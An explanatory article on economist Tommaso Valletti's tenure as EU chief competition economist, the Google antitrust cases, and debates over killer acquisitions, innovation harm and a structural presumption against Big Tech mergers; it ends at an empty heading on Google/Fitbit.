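# Tommaso Valletti on Big Tech acquisitions, AI partnerships and merger control

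## Valletti's career and his years at the European Commission

Tommaso Valletti is an Italian economist at Imperial College Business School in London who studies competition between firms and how public authorities should police it. From September 2016 to August 2019 he was chief competition economist of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. He argues that competition authorities have let the largest technology companies buy other firms too freely, that these companies should have to justify their acquisitions, and that regulators should not be as slow to act on artificial intelligence. He bases much of this argument on what he saw at the Commission.

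### Training, research and posts

Valletti's staff page at Imperial College London, *Professor Tommaso Valletti*, lists an engineering degree and a flute diploma from Turin, followed by a master's and a doctorate in economics from the London School of Economics. His field is industrial organisation, the study of how firms behave in markets where a few of them can influence prices. Many of his research questions come from telecommunications, and he has advised the European Commission, the OECD and the World Bank on network interconnection, mobile telephony and spectrum auctions.

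One of his results from that work is that when a regulator forces down one price, such as the charge for using a phone abroad, the operator may recover the money through monthly bills or smaller handset discounts. In *Imperial College Business School economist takes up senior European role* (Czyzewski, 2016), Valletti calls this the "waterbed effect", because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it bulge in another. The finding suggests caution about regulation, though he later called for much tougher intervention.

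After Brussels he headed his department at Imperial until 2023 and sat on the board of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, until 2022. In 2026 he remains a professor at Imperial, with an adjunct post at the Norwegian School of Economics. Imperial's staff page lists him as director of the competition policy network of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European association of economists, which announced his appointment in March 2022. He left the board of the UK's Payment Systems Regulator on 4 November 2025, according to the regulator's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*, though the staff page still lists him as a member.

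### Merger control and antitrust

In merger control, a public authority reviews mergers and acquisitions and may clear them, clear them with conditions or block them. The Commission's competition department, DG COMP, reviews the large deals in the EU, with size judged mainly by the firms' sales. Under the principal test, the firms together need worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each within the EU. In 2016 Valletti told Czyzewski that Brussels, not London, had ruled on a merger of the British mobile operators O2 and Three because the deal crossed a fixed turnover threshold. Because the test is based on sales and not the price paid, the purchase of a young firm with many users and little revenue can fall below the threshold.

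Firms whose deal crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and wait for its decision. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and about 90 more if it opens an in-depth investigation. To block a deal, it must show that the merger would significantly impede effective competition. In a 2021 interview published as The Counterbalance's *The European System of Monopoly*, Valletti estimated that the Commission receives about 400 notifications a year, of which perhaps 30 receive a deep assessment and 15 end in remedies.

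Two of the ideas that recur in these reviews are control and potential competition. Control is the power to exercise decisive influence over another firm. EU law treats a deal as a merger only if it confers control, so a small shareholding without special rights normally escapes review. UK law also covers deals that confer "material influence", which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, can find in a stake well below a majority. Potential competition is competition that does not exist yet but would probably arise without the deal. For example, if a search company buys a small maps company that was about to add search, the deal removes a future rival even though customers lose no existing choice on the day of the sale.

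A competition authority makes a Type 1 error when it blocks a harmless deal and a Type 2 error when it allows a harmful one. Both are hard to detect afterwards because nobody observes what would have happened under the opposite decision. A stricter rule produces more Type 1 errors and fewer Type 2 errors, and most disputes about merger policy are about which kind does more harm.

Antitrust action against abuse of dominance differs from merger control. Dominance is lawful in the EU, but Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a firm from abusing it, for instance by shutting rivals out. The authority looks at what the firm has already done, must prove that it broke the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A merger review does not require any wrongdoing, and the authority must make a forecast about the merged firm before it exists, under a deadline.

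### What the chief economist does

The Commission created the post in 2003, after the EU's General Court had overturned three of its merger prohibitions in a single year and criticised the reasoning behind them. Valletti was the fifth person to hold it, according to *The European Commission has appointed Professor Tommaso Valletti*, an announcement by the University of Rome "Tor Vergata". Holders serve short terms. For example, LexBlog reported that Emanuele Tarantino, appointed in October 2024, received a three-year term that can be extended by at most two years.

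The chief economist's team works alongside the lawyers and officials who run a case. Its main task is to state a "theory of harm", an account of exactly how a merger or practice would damage competition, and test it on data. In 2016 Valletti gave Czyzewski the example that Google might be using its power in search to gain an advantage in maps or restaurant reviews. Economists would check whether the evidence fitted that theory. Companies provide the data, usually in confidence, and their own economists work on the same figures. The two sides are meant to agree on how to analyse them.

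Valletti had about 30 people for this. Google, Facebook or Amazon, he told The Counterbalance, could put hundreds onto every case.

As chief economist, Valletti had no power to decide cases. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner throughout his term, brought proposed prohibitions and fines to the full college of commissioners, which adopted them. His opinion was one of several, including those of the case team and the Commission's lawyers. Valletti describes his role in similar terms, saying that he "contributed to" blocking mergers.

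### The three Google cases

Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission fined Google three times for abuse of dominance, for a total of about €8.25 billion. Valletti's ProMarket author page, *Tommaso Valletti*, credits him with leading the economic analysis in the Android case but doesn't list the other two cases, Shopping and AdSense. The Shopping investigation opened in 2010, and the Commission sent its formal charges in 2015, before he arrived.

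**Shopping.** In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, which lets users compare sellers' prices. Google showed this service in a prominent box at the top of its results, while its ranking algorithms demoted rival services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. The economic argument depended on how people use search results. By the Commission's figures, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, and the first result on the second page about 1%. Few users would therefore see a service on page four, however good it was, and Google could extend its power in general search to comparison shopping. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024, as reported in The New Daily's *Google loses final EU appeal in $4 billion antitrust shopping case*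 (2024).

**Android.** The decision of July 2018 concerned Google's contracts with makers of phones that run Android, its mobile operating system. The press release on the final judgment, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), sets out three kinds of restriction:

- A manufacturer that wanted Google's app store had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- A manufacturer that wanted to pre-install Google's app store and search app had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
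- Manufacturers and network operators received a share of Google's advertising revenue only if they pre-installed no competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

Habit matters to this argument too, because users tend to keep the app that comes with the phone. A rival search engine therefore gains little from being available to download. The Commission compared Android phones with Windows phones, which did not come with Google Search. More than 95% of searches on Android phones in 2016 went through Google, while the figure for Windows phones was under 25%. The comparison is only suggestive, since the buyers of the two kinds of phone may have differed. But the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a bias towards pre-installed apps existed, and held that Google had not shown that user preference or quality alone explained users' behaviour.

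In 2022 the General Court, which hears such cases first, struck out the finding on revenue sharing and cut the Commission's fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The Commission had tested whether a competitor as efficient as Google could have afforded to compensate manufacturers for losing Google's payments. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the judges found that the Commission had made errors in applying that test and had overstated how much of the market the agreements covered. The court therefore struck out the part of the decision that relied most on a numerical economic test. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and confirmed the reduced fine. It also held that proving abuse does not always require showing that a practice could exclude an equally efficient rival, which should make later cases against platforms easier to bring.

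Google's AdSense service placed search advertisements on other companies' websites, such as those of newspapers. The Commission found that from 2006 to 2016 Google had stopped these publishers from using competing ad brokers, according to Capital Brief's *Google wins EU court fight, €1.49b fine annulled*. Google at first required exclusivity in its contracts, but from 2009 it increasingly replaced this with clauses that reserved the best positions on the page for its own advertisements. A rival broker that cannot reach enough publishers cannot attract enough advertisers to grow large enough to compete. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in March 2019.

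The General Court annulled the Commission's Google AdSense decision in September 2024. It held that the Commission had not shown that the contracts deterred innovation, harmed consumers or helped Google keep its dominant position, as Fortune (2024) reported. Much of the dispute is about how long publishers were tied to Google. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The dog that did not bark (Google AdSense, C‑826/24 P)* that some publishers could have ended their contracts but did not, and that many renewed. The Commission treated publishers as tied for all those years, while the General Court wanted to know whether they had been free to switch each time a contract ended.

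On 12 November 2026 Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the judges of the Court of Justice, concluded that the General Court had demanded too much. She thought it was wrong to insist on checking each contract, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*. Schrepel finds it odd that ten weeks earlier the Commission had published guidelines under which it would itself typically look at the length of such arrangements and, where appropriate, the terms of renewal. Google owes nothing in this case for now, but Kokott proposes sending it back to the General Court, with a lower fine if Google loses. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who have set no date for a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Urges New Review of Google’s €1.49 Billion AdSense Fine* (2026).

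Two of the three fines have survived, one slightly reduced. But in another case on ProMarket's list of Valletti's work, the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2022. Valletti would probably not consider this a disgrace, since he told The Counterbalance that an authority that never loses in court lacks ambition. The delays are harder to defend. The Shopping case took almost fourteen years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment, and AdSense is still undecided ten years after Google dropped the clauses. Merger reviews have their faults, but they take only months and happen before the harm.

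### Mergers blocked and cleared

The Commission blocked five mergers during Valletti's three years.

| Date | Firms | Where the Commission expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2017 | Deutsche Börse and London Stock Exchange Group | Clearing of bonds and similar instruments |
| 5 April 2017 | HeidelbergCement and Schwenk, buying Cemex's Croatian business | Grey cement in Croatia |
| 6 February 2019 | Siemens and Alstom | Railway signalling and very high-speed trains |
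| 6 February 2019 | Wieland and Aurubis's rolled products business | Rolled copper products |
| 11 June 2019 | Tata Steel and ThyssenKrupp | Steel for packaging and for cars |

Valletti names the stock exchange, train and steel deals among those he helped to block. ProMarket credits him with leading the economic analysis on Siemens/Alstom, and the International Institute of Communications' *Tommaso Valletti (Prof)* does the same for Deutsche Börse/London Stock Exchange. Siemens/Alstom was the most political of the five. The French and German governments wanted a European champion that could compete with China's state-owned train maker, and the companies argued that Chinese competition was coming. The Commission found Chinese entry into the relevant European markets unlikely in the foreseeable future and blocked the merger.

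The Commission prohibited five deals in three years, or roughly one in 240, based on about 400 notifications a year. None of the five buyers was a large technology company. In 2018 the Commission cleared Apple's purchase of the music recognition app Shazam and Microsoft's purchase of the software platform GitHub, both without conditions. Valletti later complained that authorities had never blocked a Big Tech acquisition, a complaint that also applies to his own term.

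The Commission did attach conditions to Microsoft's $26.2 billion purchase of LinkedIn, the professional social network, which it cleared in December 2016, three months after Valletti started. ProMarket also lists this among the cases on which he led the economic analysis. The worry, similar to the one in Android, was that Microsoft could install LinkedIn on every Windows computer, build it into Office and deny competing networks the same connections. Since people join the network their colleagues already use, a lead gained this way might become permanent. Microsoft committed for five years to let computer makers leave LinkedIn off Windows, let users remove it, and preserve competing networks' ability to work with Office. These conditions protected existing rivals' access but left LinkedIn's users and data with Microsoft.

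### How the post changed him

In 2016, when he was newly appointed, Valletti told Czyzewski that Google was clearly a large company, "but in itself this means nothing". He wanted evidence of whether it abused its power. Five years later he told The Counterbalance, "I do take the view that big is bad", because he saw concentration as political power and a danger to democracy.

Valletti has said that the change began with the difference between research and public office. An academic can list the trade-offs and ask for more data, but an official has to decide in a limited time. He compared this to wearing masks in the Covid-19 pandemic, when waiting for final proof that they worked could mean acting too late. In his first big cases, the agrochemical mergers Dow/DuPont and Bayer/Monsanto, he faced the consultants and law firms that companies hire, and he came to think that their job was to create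 doubt. He also lost patience with his field's standard models, which assume that consumers gather information before they choose. In his experience, people click on the first thing they are shown. He said that after two decades of studying markets, he had to ask himself where he stood.

This is Valletti's own recollection. He gave it two years after he left the Commission, to the newsletter of an anti-monopoly group that shared his conclusions. His views had only partly changed. In 2016 he already held that concentration leads to higher prices and less choice, and in 2021 he still called himself pro-competitive and wanted decisions to rest on evidence. But the kind of harm he was prepared to count had changed. The test in EU merger law is whether a deal impedes competition in a market. A DG COMP economist can assess that using prices, shares and innovation, while the law has no test for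 a company's political power.

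## Acquisitions that replace the buyer's own innovation

EU merger law counts lost innovation as a harm, and Valletti's main economic argument about technology deals concerns innovation by the buyer. He made it in *How Tech Rolls* (2020), written with Cristina Caffarra, a competition consultant, and Gregory Crawford, an economist at the University of Zurich. They argue that a large platform that buys a young company often gives up a product it would otherwise have built itself, so customers have one product where they might have had two.

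### Killer and reverse killer acquisitions

A killer acquisition is the purchase of a young firm to end a project that might have competed with the buyer. The term comes from research by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma on the pharmaceutical industry. They cautiously estimated that after about 6% of deals, the buyer ended a drug project that overlapped with its own. Caffarra and colleagues don't regard 6% as small, because a single lost drug might have competed with a monopolist.

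A reverse killer acquisition is a purchase after which the buyer drops, or never starts, its own competing project. Suppose a payments company is developing a card reader for small shops. It then buys a start-up that already sells one and closes its own project. The start-up's reader stays on sale and may improve, but the buyer's competing reader never reaches the shops.

Caffarra and colleagues think that acquisitions in technology replace the buyer's own innovation more often than they kill the start-up's product. They give no count, and one would be hard to produce. Researchers can define drug markets fairly clearly and find out what became of each project. In technology they usually can't do either, and a project that a company never started leaves even less evidence than one it cancelled.

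### Buying or building

One of the argument's three premises is that large platforms choose between buying and building. They have the engineers and the money to enter a neighbouring market, and according to Caffarra and colleagues, their internal documents often compare the two options.

Another premise is that many of these buyers would have built their own product if they had been unable to buy one. The evidence varies from deal to deal. Internal documents may show that a company had planned a product or begun work on it, but they become less informative once lawyers start to vet them. Buyers also insist during a review that they could not have built the product alone.

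Finally, two rival efforts have to serve consumers better than one. Caffarra and colleagues point to video streaming, where Netflix innovated early and Amazon and Apple later built their own services. This competition limited the power of media groups such as Disney and Comcast. If Amazon and Apple had each bought an existing service instead, viewers would probably have had fewer to choose from.

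The deals that Caffarra and colleagues cite show that the premise about what buyers would have built is the hardest to establish. The CMA investigated two of them in depth. PayPal was intent on developing in-store payment services for small merchants, and it bought iZettle, which provided them. Amazon took a minority stake in the food delivery company Deliveroo, and the CMA considered whether this would deter Amazon from returning to restaurant delivery in the UK. The CMA cleared both deals without conditions. Amazon also had less incentive to stay out of the market than it would have had after a full purchase, because a minority shareholder receives only part of the profit it would protect by staying out.

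The CMA did block a third deal over a similar concern, Sabre's purchase of Farelogix, which supplied software to airlines. A US court rejected the Justice Department's challenge to it. Caffarra's consultancy advised on all three cases, while Crawford and Valletti had no part in them. The cases show that an authority can take the theory seriously enough to open a long investigation, but not that PayPal or Amazon would have built a rival product.

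Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, which made wearable fitness trackers, is even weaker support. Caffarra and colleagues mention it as an example of a platform entering a neighbouring field by acquisition, but offer no evidence that Google was developing a competing tracker. Caffarra and Valletti wrote a separate article on the deal, about privacy as a competition issue.

### A worked example

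An invented example shows how much the effect of an acquisition depends on what the buyer would have built without it. Suppose one product is worth 10 to consumers and two rival products are together worth 25, more than double, because rivals also push down each other's prices. The start-up succeeds with probability 0.6 alone and 0.9 if the platform buys it, since the platform brings money and customers. Without the deal, the platform builds its own working product with probability p, whether or not the start-up succeeds.

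| Result without the deal | Probability | Value to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Both products | 0.6p | 25 |
| Only the start-up's product | 0.6(1 − p) | 10 |
| Only the platform's product | 0.4p | 10 |
| Neither | 0.4(1 − p) | 0 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives 15p + 6 − 6p + 4p, or 6 + 13p, as what consumers can expect without the deal. With the deal, they can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9. The deal therefore harms them if 13p is greater than 3, which means p is above about 0.23.

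If the platform would never have built its own product, the deal raises the expected value from 6 to 9, and an authority should welcome it. If the platform would have built one half the time, consumers lose 3.5. The threshold for harm depends heavily on the value of rivalry. If two competing products were worth only 12, the deal would do harm only when p, the probability that the platform would have built its own product, exceeded about 0.58.

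The platform knows p better than anyone else and has an incentive to understate it. Caffarra and colleagues see this as a reason to make the most dominant firms justify their acquisitions.

### The model of mergers and innovation

While at the Commission, Valletti and two of its economists published a model that gives a formal basis for the belief that two efforts are better than one. In *A simple model of mergers and innovation*, Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017) consider several identical laboratories that try to discover a new product, such as a treatment for a disease. Each lab decides how much to spend, and spending more raises its chance of success. A lab earns the most if it alone succeeds, and less if one other lab also succeeds. If three or more labs succeed, competition eliminates all profit.

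Two of the labs then merge. To use invented figures, suppose that a sole successful product earns 100, and that two independent labs earn 30 each if both succeed. A single owner of both products would earn 110 in total, because it wouldn't undercut itself but its products would still take sales from each other. If one lab has already succeeded, a second success is worth 30 to an independent rival but only 10 to the merged firm. If the other lab fails, success is worth 100 with or without the merger. The merged firm therefore has less to gain from research overall, and spends less on it.

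In this model, the merging labs always cut their effort, the remaining rivals increase theirs, and consumers are always worse off. Total effort falls only if the industry is concentrated enough, as Lefouili and Madio (2025) explain in *Mergers and Investments*, a survey of this research.

In a second model, Federico, Langus and Valletti looked at firms that improve existing products. A merger reduces price competition, which made improvements more profitable in their simulations. But an improvement to one of the merged firm's products also draws customers away from its other product. This effect was stronger in the simulations, so innovation fell when the merger brought no cost savings or sharing of knowledge.

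The Commission reasoned in a similar way about Dow/DuPont, a merger between two companies that developed pesticides. It cleared the merger in March 2017, but only after DuPont agreed to sell much of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. A more traditional analysis would have asked whether the two firms were developing similar products for the same market. Todino, van de Walle and Stoican (2019), in *EU Merger Control and Harm to Innovation*, consider the Commission's broader approach a profound change. Denicolò and Polo (2019), in *The Innovation Theory of Harm*, also criticise it, noting that the Commission extended its analysis to research labs and long-term projects, where nobody yet knows which products will result.

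In ProMarket's *Mergers Are Bad for Innovation* (2017), Valletti recalls that some people accused the Commission of "crystal ball gazing" or of predicting the winner of the 2022 World Cup. He answered that the industry had gone from about 40 pesticide firms in the 1960s to about five big ones by 2017. A year later the Commission cleared Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, again with remedies to protect innovation. That deal had raised concerns about research in genetically modified seeds, agricultural chemicals and digital farming.

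The agrochemical companies already had laboratories that officials could examine. When a platform buys a start-up, the platform's own competing laboratory may exist only as a proposal in a planning document. The model's result applies to such a deal only to the extent that the platform would have done the research.

### Duplication and efficiencies

Two labs working on the same problem may waste money. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo argued in 2018 that Federico, Langus and Valletti had left this problem out by assuming that the merged firm would run both labs equally. Lefouili and Madio explain that a merged firm might prefer to close one lab and put all its effort into the other. If extra spending in a single lab remains almost as productive as before, a discovery is then at least as likely as with two competing labs.

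Caffarra and colleagues reject the objection. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 insight that a firm tries harder when a rival might overtake it. They also point to the "kill zone", the area around a dominant platform's main business in which investors are reluctant to fund start-ups. If some challengers never get started, the remaining independent efforts matter more. Consumers may also benefit greatly where two efforts would lead to competing products. In the worked example, the deal could do harm even if a second product added nothing to the first, because two attempts are more likely than one to produce at least one success. In that case, the deal would do harm if p exceeded 0.75. But this calculation leaves out the cost of the second attempt, which is the basis of the objection.

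Mergers can also make research more productive, for example when each firm has knowledge that the other lacks. Valletti and his co-authors accept this, but think the firms should have to prove such gains because only they have the inside knowledge. *Horizontal mergers and innovation* (2018), a post on the competition law blog Chilling Competition, supports Valletti on this point, since EU law already has an efficiency defence for such claims. The defence may offer little in practice. Gürkaynak and Teece (*Integrating innovation concepts into the merger control context*, 2025) complain that authorities often accept speculative harms to innovation while dismissing equally forward-looking benefits.

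More recent theory has weakened the claim that mergers reduce innovation. Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, question the common assumption that a firm earns nothing if its research fails, since an established company usually keeps selling its existing products. Once they account for this, a merger can raise or lower research spending, depending partly on how much the firms were investing before. Pietola, Tarantino and Zenger, in *Mergers, Innovation Efficiencies, and the Investment Channel*, find that when firms compete for a contract, a merger without synergies leaves innovation unchanged but still makes the customer pay more.

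That last result is close to what Moraga-González and Motchenkova find for consumers. In their examples with single-product firms and no synergies, consumers seldom gain even when research increases, because higher prices cancel out the benefit. Consumers are more likely to gain when the firms sell many products and few of them overlap. This complicates Valletti's argument, since a platform that buys a start-up often fits that description.

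Valletti returned to the subject in 2025 in *Economics Letters*, with "The innovation theory of harm in merger control: Some clarifications". Lefouili and Madio connect his paper with a model by Mukherjee in which a merger can increase research spending and a discovery in either lab lowers costs for both halves of the merged firm. Valletti observes, much as Moraga-González and Motchenkova do, that the increase depends on this sharing. If he is right, the model supports only mergers that share knowledge. The two sides differ mainly about how often such benefits occur and how far to trust firms that promise them.

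### The prospect of a sale

Critics such as Jonathan Barnett, Geoffrey Manne, Samuel Bowman and Dirk Auer argue that rules protecting existing start-ups from buyers may prevent new ones from being founded, because people found and fund start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. Economists call this "entry for buyout". In *Unblocking the growth pipeline*, Hammarback, Nilausen and Sjahid (2025) add that start-ups may be good at inventing while established firms are better at bringing inventions to market. They warn that stricter merger control could suppress growth.

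The worked example can take this into account. Suppose the start-up is always founded if a sale is possible, but only half the time if the authorities forbid such sales. Consumers can then expect 3 + 11.5p without sales, and allowing sales does harm only if p exceeds about 0.52, more than twice the original threshold. Halving the chance that the start-up is founded is a severe assumption, though, because a founder who can't sell to the dominant platform may still find another buyer or list the company on a stock exchange.

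Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer examined how start-up purchases by large technology companies affect venture funding, using data on 32,367 venture capital deals and 392 such purchases between 2010 and 2020. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023), a summary by a Washington think tank, reports that venture investment increased in the parts of the industry where the purchases took place. The increase was statistically significant, but the finding concerns the short run. It counts against a general fear that these purchases scare investors away. It doesn't show whether the new start-ups set out to challenge the platforms or to sell to them, or whether the extra funding produced more innovation.

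Bauer and Prado, in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups*, also defend deals after which the start-up disappears as a separate business. Employees hold much of a young company's knowledge, and a buyer can combine that knowledge with its own. On this view, discontinuing the start-up's product is poor evidence that the deal caused harm.

*The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* models the US economy, with values chosen to match data on firms. In the model, a ban on start-up acquisitions leads fewer people to found start-ups, as the critics expect, but established firms do more innovation of their own. Caffarra and colleagues describe this same effect on established firms, although the model covers such firms in general and not only technology platforms.

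### Evidence from digital acquisitions

*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) is the most detailed recent study and covers 1,190 start-ups bought by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Florian Ederer also worked on the original pharmaceutical study. He, Seibel and Simcoe linked the start-ups to US patents and to their employees' career histories. They divided patents into 1,289 narrow technical classes and found 303 in which at least one of the acquired start-ups held a patent.

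The eight companies tended to buy in classes where patenting was already rising, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit of their purchases. Ederer and colleagues therefore matched 275 of these classes with others of similar size and growth but no purchases. After a first purchase, patenting grew faster than in the matched classes only if more purchases followed. They found no significant change in classes with just one purchase.

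They also counted how often later patents cited the start-ups' patents, a common measure of an invention's influence. After a purchase, each patent received about 1.1 more citations a year, against an average of 0.8 for the comparison patents. The increase was still 0.85 when they left out citations by the buyer. They conclude that the deals promote technological progress on average, though they don't rule out killer acquisitions in individual cases.

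This is good evidence against the idea that large technology companies mostly suppress the technology they buy. The evidence is still limited, because only about a third of the start-ups held any patents (17% of those Facebook bought), and the buyers may have known which fields were about to grow. The study provides much less evidence about reverse killer acquisitions, because it tracks the start-ups' inventions and not the projects the buyers abandoned. Citations to a start-up's patents can rise even if the buyer's own team stops work.

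The companies seldom bought into fields they knew nothing about, which bears on whether they could have built the technology themselves. In about nine out of ten cases in which a company first bought into a technical class, it already held patents there. This was true in 98 of 103 cases for Microsoft and 89 of 97 for Google. However, the companies' shares of all patents in these classes were generally small, often below 3%, and holding patents in a class does not show that a company planned a product there.

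More than half of the start-ups' employees left within three years of the purchase. The increase in citations was smaller where more of them stayed, perhaps because people who leave take their knowledge to other firms. Many departures could also mean that the buyer made little use of what it bought. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* describes deals, such as Apple's purchase of Lala and Google's purchase of Bump, in which a buyer delays or neglects a start-up's technology without intending to kill it.

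Ederer and colleagues also found that the eight companies' combined share of patents in a class rose as they made more purchases there. Patenting can therefore increase while the number of independent owners falls. Polo, who made one of the best-known criticisms of the innovation theory of harm, has since examined a related danger in *The RAND Journal of Economics*. Bocconi University, where he teaches, describes it as the risk that many seemingly harmless purchases permanently strengthen the largest companies and make it harder for true competitors to emerge.

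## Why merger enforcement is weak, and who should carry the burden of proof

Competition authorities have examined few of the small purchases that worry Polo. In *How to Tame the Tech Giants*, a 2021 ProMarket article, Valletti wrote that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had bought about 1,000 companies in 20 years, and that no regulator in the world had blocked any of these purchases. He told The Counterbalance that nobody had assessed 97% of them.

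### The enforcement record

Valletti estimates that about 15,000 mergers take place in Europe each year and that firms notify the Commission of about 400 of them. He counts 30 prohibitions in 8,000 cases since 1990, or one in 267. Similarly, the Commission reported in *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (April 2026) that over 99% of its merger decisions in the previous ten years were clearances, about 95% of them unconditional.

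The figures for technology companies are harder to check, and Valletti gives no source for the 97%, but they are plausible. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 616 purchases worth over $1 million that the same five companies made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them to US authorities.

Price changes after mergers are better evidence of weak enforcement than a low rate of prohibition, because companies may avoid proposing deals they expect authorities to block. Lancieri and Valletti's *Towards an effective merger review policy* (2024) cites a review of mergers that authorities had examined and approved, in which prices rose in 52% of cases. That is a poor result for a system meant to prevent price increases. Valletti's remark that "all the prices went up", in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Structural Presumption for Merger Review* (2023),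 goes much further than this finding.

His "zero" is now out of date. Authorities have since challenged several purchases by the five companies:

| Date | Purchase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Meta (formerly Facebook) and Giphy, a library of animated images | The CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy |
| January 2023 | Meta and Within, a maker of virtual reality fitness apps | A US court refused to stop the deal |
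| April 2023 | Microsoft and the games company Activision Blizzard | The CMA blocked the deal, then cleared a revised version in October |
| January 2024 | Amazon and iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners | Amazon withdrew after the Commission raised objections |

Other technology companies have also met more resistance. The Commission blocked Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli in September 2023, and Adobe abandoned its planned purchase of the design software company Figma that December. These cases show that authorities can stop technology deals under existing law, but such cases are still very few compared with the number of purchases.

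### Why authorities rarely say no

Valletti thinks officials are too afraid of losing in court. He told The Counterbalance that the stigma of a reversed decision "freezes people from taking novel approaches". His main example is the agrochemical mergers. The Commission won large concessions by predicting that the mergers would reduce innovation, but he says it drew so much criticism that it effectively stopped using the theory. The experience changed his mind about economics in merger cases. He had thought while in office that broader models would improve decisions, but by 2023 he thought every addition gave the companies' consultants more to dispute.

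He also complains about market definition, the step in which an authority decides which products compete, so that it can calculate market shares. When Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, the discussion centred on the supply of photo apps, which officials thought would be of limited interest to advertisers. This missed the possibility that Instagram would become a rival social network. But ProMarket's *Consumer Welfare Is Dead. What Do We Do Instead?* (2023) describes market definition in Europe as "increasingly an afterthought", which officials fit to the theory of harm at the end.

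Staff are scarce as well. Valletti says the CMA has 600 people for a country of 60 million, while DG COMP has fewer than 1,000 for half a billion. That is about ten officials per million people in the UK and two in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because EU countries also have their own competition authorities.

The merging companies know far more about their business than the officials do, and lawyers control what they disclose. During the agrochemical cases, Valletti could never talk to a company scientist. In the Qualcomm case, he met academic economists who had built a model for the company and asked them how the model's results would change under a different assumption. He says a lawyer immediately told them not to answer.

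Weak merger enforcement stems from a belief that blocking a harmless deal is worse than allowing a harmful one. The usual argument is that new competitors will soon correct a mistaken clearance, while nobody can recover the innovation lost through a mistaken prohibition. Valletti thinks the technology industry has disproved this, since its leading platforms have kept their positions for so long.

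Authorities often avoid the choice by clearing a deal with conditions, an approach Valletti distrusts. When Ticketmaster merged with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010, it promised not to require venues to use its ticketing in order to get Live Nation's events. According to Valletti, it did so anyway, arguing that the promise applied only to the events as a whole, not to individual ones. He also cites two FTC studies as evidence that forced sales of parts of a business often fail. The FTC itself was more positive in the later study, from 2017, and concluded that over 80% of its merger orders had maintained or restored competition.

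### How the presumption would work

Valletti proposes a rebuttable structural presumption, under which the law would treat a purchase by a very large firm as harmful unless the firm proved otherwise. In his 2021 version, the authorities would list exceptionally large or economically powerful firms and revise the list every five years. A listed firm would have to prove that an acquisition would benefit consumers and that these benefits would be impossible without it. If it couldn't, the authority would block the deal.

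ProMarket's *Structuring a Structural Presumption* (2023), a policy paper by Valletti and the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri, proposes three kinds of indicator for deciding when the presumption applies:

- **The firm:** its sales, stock market value or profit margins. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes standing duties on the largest platforms, already selects companies partly by sales, market value and number of users.
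- **The deal:** a price far above what similar companies are worth, which may mean that the buyer is paying to remove a competitor.
- **The industry:** a high level of concentration.

Lancieri and Valletti suggest a concentration threshold of 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an HHI of 1,000, and five with 20% each give 2,000. The 2023 US guidelines use a higher threshold. They presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market.

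Their 2024 article leaves the thresholds for firm size open but suggests possible industry thresholds, such as a 30% share for the buyer or 50% for the four largest firms together. It also explains what a firm would have to prove:

1. It could not achieve the same benefits through its own investment.
2. No less restrictive arrangement, such as a licence, would achieve them.
3. Consumers or suppliers would clearly gain, for example through lower prices or more research.

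The firm would have to commit to delivering these gains by a certain date, and an authority could require it to undo the merger if they did not appear. The standard of proof would rise with the firm's size, the market's concentration and the overlap between the two businesses. Valletti, whose slogan is "make, don't buy", went further in the Capitol Forum call. He would make rebuttal "almost impossible" for the most dominant firms, which would turn the presumption into a near-ban for them.

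The economic basis is a result about mergers between direct rivals. In a standard model, where firms choose how much to produce, a merger raises prices unless it also cuts costs. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two firms' market shares, with firm 1 the more efficient, and let ε measure how strongly demand responds to price. Prices fall only if the merger reduces firm 1's cost of producing an extra unit by a proportion greater than

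s₂ / (ε − s₁)

If ε is 1.5, firms with shares of 30% and 10% need to save more than 8%. Firms with 60% and 30% need to save more than 33%, which few mergers could achieve. This supports a presumption against mergers between large rivals.

The result is of little use for judging a platform's purchase of a company in another market, because s₂ is then zero and so is the required saving. Valletti would still apply the presumption to such deals, and gives Amazon's purchase of the supermarket chain Whole Foods as an example. His practical concern is that an authority that first had to prove that two firms were rivals would be arguing about market definition again. The economic case against these deals has to rest on potential competition, including from products the buyer would otherwise have built itself.

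### The presumption applied to Google and Fitbit

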